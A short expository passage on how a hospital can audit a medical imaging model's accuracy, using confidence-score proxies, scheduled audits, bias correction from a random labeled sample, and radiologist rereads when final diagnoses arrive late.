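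Proxies can make the audits more efficient. Li and colleagues give three reasons for manual review or extra labels: strong disagreement between MOVAL's confidence scores, estimated performance below the acceptable level, and estimated class frequencies far from those in the source. The hospital should also keep some audits on a fixed schedule, since a confident model can fail without triggering any of these warnings.

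The hospital can also combine the two kinds of evidence by averaging the predicted probability of a correct answer over all scans, then subtracting the average overestimate found in the audited sample. If those probabilities account for 30% of the variation in whether the model is right, about 38 labels with the proxy give the same precision as 54 without it. The correction removes the proxy's systematic error at that hospital if the audited scans are a random sample and are correctly labeled.

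Some labels, such as the final diagnoses in breast screening, arrive too late for a monthly audit. Radiologists can reread a sample sooner, but they also miss some cancers, so until the diagnoses arrive, the audit can measure only agreement with radiologists, not accuracy.
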